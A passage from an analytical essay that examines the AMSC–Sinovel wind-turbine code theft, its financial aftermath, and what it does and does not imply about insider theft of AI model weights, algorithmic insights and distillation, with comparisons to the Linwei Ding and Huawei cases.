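AMSC's accounting made the collapse look more sudden than it was. The company had counted shipments to Sinovel as revenue on delivery, but later concluded that it could not be reasonably sure of payment. Correcting this reduced its revenue for the last three months of 2010 from $114.2 million to $31.6 million and turned a profit of $16 million into a loss of $18.2 million. Most of this resulted from Sinovel's failure to pay, but AMSC also admitted serious weaknesses in how it checked customers' credit and recorded sales. Ogg (2011) reported in *Alt-Energy Watch* that the review delayed AMSC's annual report and that Nasdaq warned it might delist the shares.

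AMSC's contract required Sinovel to provide a bank's letter of credit two weeks before each shipment, for 95 percent of its value, according to the Institute of International Banking Law and Practice's *2012 LC Case Summaries* (2012). Shareholders who sued AMSC alleged that it had shipped goods without these letters. If they were right, enforcing the requirement would have protected AMSC from much of the loss from Sinovel's unpaid bills, with or without a theft. A judge dismissed the shareholders' main fraud claims because they had not shown that AMSC knew the letters were missing. AMSC later agreed to a $10 million settlement of claims that it had recorded revenue too early, the Worcester Business Journal reported in *AMSC Settles Lawsuit for $10M*.

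### Would Sinovel have broken the contracts without the code?

Sinovel was developing another source of converters before the download. In spring 2011, before the theft was known, Konrad reported in *Is Sinovel Planning to Replace American Superconductor?* that Sinovel owned 22.5 percent of Guotong, which had started making converters in 2010. His lead came from a fund that was betting against AMSC's shares, but AMSC later found Guotong converters in Sinovel turbines, which supports it. Konrad thought Guotong could not yet replace AMSC. He expected Sinovel to resume buying from AMSC later that year but doubted that its purchases would grow. Because he did not know about the stolen code, his forecast is a useful estimate of what might have happened without it.

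The refused shipment also included parts for 3-megawatt turbines. American Superconductor believed that Sinovel had obtained source code only for the 1.5-megawatt model, so the theft did not give Sinovel a direct replacement for everything it refused. Sinovel also could have stopped paying for goods it had already received without the stolen software.

The negotiations in March 2011, however, suggest that the theft contributed to the collapse. Sinovel wanted a custom version of LVRT that needed modified software and extra hardware, and late that month it asked AMSC for the hardware at no extra cost. On 31 March AMSC agreed, on condition that Sinovel accept the scheduled deliveries. Sinovel refused, saying it had too many parts already. Sinovel had to upgrade thousands of turbines, so it would have had a strong reason to keep negotiating if it had no other way to get the upgrade. It may have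 been unable to afford the deliveries, but its refusal is easier to understand if it expected Karabasevic to supply the upgrade.

Sinovel's explanation in March was excess stock. By September it was blaming the grid requirements instead, and its brand manager, Xiao Qiang, said AMSC had offered no solution despite several years of requests, according to *AMSC sues Sinovel over breach of contract and IP infringement* (Wang, 2011). The March negotiations show that LVRT was a real issue between the companies, but they contradict the claim that AMSC had nothing to offer.

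At trial, Sinovel again said that AMSC had not fulfilled its contract. The Justice Department says the evidence showed that Sinovel meant to avoid paying the $800 million. That evidence concerns Sinovel's purpose, and the jury could convict without deciding how much of AMSC's later losses the theft had caused. The judge's finding of more than $550 million in losses "from the theft" comes closer to an official answer. That is well below the $800 million AMSC claimed, and the published accounts do not describe how he allowed for orders that Sinovel might have cancelled anyway.

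Without the code, Sinovel would probably have bought less, paid late and tried to renegotiate prices, while still needing AMSC for upgrades and many of its converters. AMSC would have had a bad year and a lower share price. The theft made it much easier for Sinovel to stop buying altogether, so the theft probably accounts for a large part of the lost future orders and a smaller part of the unpaid bills. There is too little evidence to express this as a percentage.

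### What Sinovel gained, and what became of it

The Center for American Progress thought that Sinovel's engineers would have needed years to develop AMSC's technology themselves. If so, the theft mainly saved Sinovel time, which mattered because the new grid rules were about to take effect.

Sinovel did not prosper for long. In 2010 it installed 4.39 gigawatts of turbines in China, about 23 percent of the national market, making it the country's largest turbine manufacturer. Bloomberg still called it the largest in July 2018, but that was years out of date. Sinovel had by then closed its subsidiaries in the United States, Belgium, Italy and Canada, as Energia.gr's *Sinovel Wind to Shut Four International Subsidiaries* reported. American prosecutors said that it "fled" the United States in 2013 to avoid prosecution. Avoiding prosecution may be part of the reason for the closures, but it would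 not explain the other three, and Sinovel said that it was shutting units with little potential.

In 2015 the securities regulator fined Sinovel 600,000 yuan for inflating its 2011 earnings and fined or banned seven executives. Investors' lawsuits over the fraud continued until November 2018. Sinovel's shares closed below 1 yuan on 20 consecutive trading days from 16 March to 13 April 2020, which was grounds for delisting under the Shanghai exchange's rules. The exchange scheduled the delisting for 2 July, according to Sinovel's notice to shareholders, *关于整理期结束及摘牌后续有关事项安排的公告* (2020).

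The code may have been useful to Sinovel despite this decline. It could solve a software problem in one model of turbine, but it could not create demand in a glutted market or undo Sinovel's false accounting. Without the code, Sinovel would have had to pay for upgrades or leave turbines without them, and it might have declined faster. The licence in the 2018 settlement suggests that the software still had some value to Sinovel seven years after the theft. But Sinovel also lost the supplier that had helped design its larger turbines, and this may have hurt it more than the code helped.

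### AMSC's recovery

AMSC survived by shrinking and finding customers outside China. AMSC (2026) reported revenue of $299.2 million for the year to March 2026, up 34 percent, and about $280 million of orders due within 12 months. That revenue is slightly more than the $286.6 million of the year in which Sinovel broke with AMSC, but below the $316 million of the year before, even without adjusting for inflation.

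AMSC made its first annual profit in the year to March 2010, when Sinovel provided 70 percent of its sales. The break with Sinovel therefore ended a short boom that had depended on a single customer, and AMSC took about 15 years to reach similar sales without Sinovel.

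## What the case shows about theft of AI model weights and code

The verdict against Sinovel is not a legal precedent, because a jury's finding about one company's conduct does not bind other courts. The Seventh Circuit's 2015 decision does carry weight in later cases, but it concerns when a foreign defendant may appeal, not what counts as theft. The Sinovel case is therefore only an example for thinking about the theft of AI technology, and its usefulness depends on how closely such a theft resembles it.

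### How people have used the case

People drew general lessons from the case long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2013 the Center for American Progress wanted theft of this kind on the agenda for the next high-level talks between the United States and China. After the verdict, the local US attorney said in a Justice Department statement that the theft of ideas was "not a business dispute; it's a crime". Mayers, the FBI agent, wrote in Recharge that Chinese firms had been getting away with stealing American technology for decades.

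The link to AI came in October 2023, when the intelligence chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes") appeared together in public at Stanford University. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said there that China was "keenly interested in stealing our AI" and recruited insiders at businesses, according to a Hoover Institution transcript (2023). CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft* covered the chiefs' warnings, including those about AI. Its only example of a victim was a wind-turbine technology company that lost its sales and nearly 700 jobs after a Chinese company stole its secrets. The article named neither company, but the details match AMSC and Sinovel.

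CBS News did not explain what a wind-turbine case implies about AI. The argument would be roughly that a rival can get past a developer's technical protection by paying one insider, that it can use what it takes, and that the theft ruins the developer. Investigators then discover the theft and a court punishes it. The argument would also hold that Sinovel behaved as Chinese companies generally do, so AI developers should expect the same treatment. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

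### Whether one insider is enough

One insider with a password was enough at AMSC, and AI security specialists also worry about insiders. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, examines how outsiders might obtain algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It lists 44 methods of attack and draws on consultations with 20 experts, who consistently put human intelligence first, a category that includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting candidates in jobs. The experts also thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit a company's former employees. Windtec had a related weakness, since Karabasevic still had access to its network for weeks after he resigned.

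The case only partly matches the experts' concerns, though. They worried a great deal about staff who give secrets away by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences, but Karabasevic acted deliberately. Their ranking is also based on judgment, not on a count of thefts.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is a closer comparison. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023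 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

Like Karabasevic, Ding was a single employee with legitimate access who copied files for months. But Karabasevic had a buyer who told him what it needed, while Ding appears to have been working mostly for himself.

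Neither man took model weights, which may be easier to guard than source code. AMSC could not keep its source code from its programmers, who had to read and edit it to do their jobs. Few people at an AI developer need a copy of the weights to use or study a model, so the developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers. Insights are harder to contain because they also exist in documents, on screens and in people's heads.

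Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, the third of which should stop most insiders. It includes classifying information, running an insider-threat programme and dividing up the network, and they think an ordinary company could manage it. An insider can defeat technical protection, but we can't tell from two successful thefts how often insiders try and fail.

### What a thief could do with the files

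Sinovel was unusually well placed to use the stolen software because it had thousands of compatible turbines and an AMSC engineer to adapt the code. An AI company's rival might be as well placed, depending on what it stole.

| | AMSC's source code | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough to email | A terabyte for a model with a trillion weights of one byte each | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
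| What the thief needs | Turbines with AMSC's electronics | AI chips and software to run the model | Chips, data and skilled engineers to train a new model |
| Ease of modification | Readable, but Sinovel needed an AMSC engineer's help | Hard to read, but further training changes the model's behaviour | Adaptable to the thief's own systems |
| Useful life | Sinovel still wanted a licence after seven years | Commercially short, because better models keep appearing | From weeks to years |

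Weights are the easiest of the three to use. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who holds them can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any more research. Weights are as hard to read as compiled code but easier to change. A thief with moderate skill can train a stolen model further on new examples, and might remove its safeguards that way.

The commercial value of stolen weights probably falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. AMSC's code kept its value far longer because the turbines it controlled stayed in service for years. However, a stolen model keeps its capabilities, so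 if it could help someone build a weapon when it was stolen, it can still do so years later.

Insights can be worth more than any single model because they improve every model that the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have made all their later models more useful, but would not have gained a working model and would still have needed the chips and engineers to train their own.

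Ding's files resemble insights more than weights, and his case shows that someone can have files and still be far from using them. Prosecutors pointed to documents about copying and improving Google's computing platform for China. His defence lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The judge also thought little of the scheme, calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A new company with blueprints for an AI chip still has to get the chip made, while Sinovel could load the stolen software onto a turbine and test it the same month.

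### Why distillation is a different problem

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A customer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The customer never obtains the stronger model's weights or code. It needs its own model and the chips to train it, and the imitation is usually weaker in places. Sinovel would have done something similar if it had recorded how an AMSC-controlled turbine responded to voltage drops and then written its own program to respond the same way.

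The White House has accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But a customer who distils a model uses answers the developer sent it, whereas Karabasevic handed over files AMSC had tried to keep secret. US trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering in itself as an improper way to learn a secret. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. A customer who opens accounts under false names to get around those terms might still break the law.

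The defences differ too. Limiting employees' access to files does not stop distillation, which a developer has to look for in its customers' behaviour. The Sinovel case is therefore poor evidence about distillation, even if the same rival might try both distillation and theft.

### Whether theft would ruin an AI developer

The AMSC case is a weak guide to the theft of AI model weights and code, because the thief, Sinovel, was also the customer that provided most of AMSC's revenue, and the theft was only part of the reason for AMSC's collapse.

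A large AI developer sells to many businesses and individuals. To do comparable damage, a thief would have to win those customers over with the stolen model. That would require a large number of chips, and many American and European companies would hesitate to buy from the thief. A thief who published the weights could do more harm, because any company with suitable hardware could then offer the same model at a lower price. A small developer that relied on one model or one large customer would be in a position more like AMSC's.

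Later cases do not suggest that theft usually ruins the victim. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, was accused of stealing from companies including Cisco, T-Mobile and Fujitsu, which are all still large businesses. Google also seems to have suffered little from Ding's theft. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the judge ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. That figure may be a poor measure of what the files were worth, and Google would have suffered more if a capable competitor had used them.

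The comparison with AMSC also leaves out the harm that worries many AI security specialists most. Nobody can use wind-turbine software to develop a weapon, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some stolen insights could make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire. The theft might then harm other people even if the developer remained profitable.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

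AMSC did not catch Karabasevic copying the code and learned of the theft only from one of Sinovel's turbines. Copying at Huawei was also discovered through its products. More than two decades ago, Huawei's lawyer acknowledged that lines of Cisco's source code had been found in its software.

A company that stole model weights could run them in its own data centre and never show them to anyone outside. If it sold access to the model, the answers might arouse suspicion, but a distilled model could give similar answers. The original developer would therefore have to rely mainly on detecting the copying. Google detected Ding's copying and reported it, according to The Next Web. But he had been uploading files for a year, and in December 2023 he was still able to download them to his own computer.

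Both engineers received light sentences. Karabasevic served no more than about a year. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count, but on 1 September 2026 he was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

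In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding's theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require a trial, so the government can use them against companies that prosecutors cannot bring to court, but they may have little effect on a company that does no business with Americans.

Prosecuting companies takes a long time. Almost seven years passed between Karabasevic's download and the verdict against Sinovel. American prosecutors charged Huawei in early 2019, and a jury in Brooklyn reached its verdict on 24 November 2026. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

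Delays like these matter more in AI than in wind power. If the computing power needed to match a stolen model kept halving every eight months, it would fall about a thousandfold in the time it took to convict Sinovel. A verdict that late could still punish the thief, but it could not undo much of the advantage gained from the theft.

Known thefts also do not show how many others go undiscovered. Sinovel's theft might never have been discovered if AMSC had not programmed its test software to stop the turbine on a set date.

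### Whether Sinovel represents Chinese companies

Sinovel became well known because the evidence was strong enough for prosecutors to expect to win and the victim's losses were large enough to interest journalists. Such cases show that some Chinese companies steal technology, but not how many do, or whether they do it more often than companies elsewhere. Wray told CBS News that the FBI had around 2,000 active investigations into Chinese efforts to steal information. That suggests a large problem, and the FBI has evidence that outsiders cannot see. But not every investigation leads to a conviction, and the share of Chinese companies involved cannot be worked out from the number of investigations.

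Huawei's trial is the best recent test of a broad accusation against one company. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, some of which concerned bank fraud and business in countries under US sanctions. Prosecutors described a long pattern of theft, including a robotic arm that a Huawei worker took from a competitor's lab so it could be measured. But the jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that presented it as a criminal enterprise. Its lawyers argued that prosecutors had built a grand conspiracy out of isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees. The verdict falls between the two accounts, and Huawei plans to appeal the convictions.

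The Ding case shows how easily a Chinese company can be mistaken for the Chinese state. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen AI secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

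MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme. But Courthouse News reported that the judge said at an earlier hearing that it was "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's dealings with state bodies in November that he had meant to help them the previous spring. The ruling means that the case, like Sinovel's, is evidence of theft for commercial gain, though it does not prove that the Chinese government had no interest in Google's technology.

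China rejects the accusations. It told CBS News in 2023 that it opposed "groundless allegations and smears", and Chinese officials have called American actions against the country's companies "economic bullying". After the convictions of Sinovel and Huawei, China cannot credibly deny that Chinese companies steal, but a denial that the government directed those thefts is harder to dismiss, because neither jury had to find that it did in order to convict.

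Treating Sinovel as typical of China could also lead a developer to watch the wrong people. The engineer who sold AMSC's code was a Serbian working in Austria, so he was not in the group that David Vigneault, then head of Canada's intelligence service, warned about at Stanford. According to the Hoover Institution, Vigneault said that Chinese law could force people of Chinese origin anywhere in the world to help China's intelligence service.
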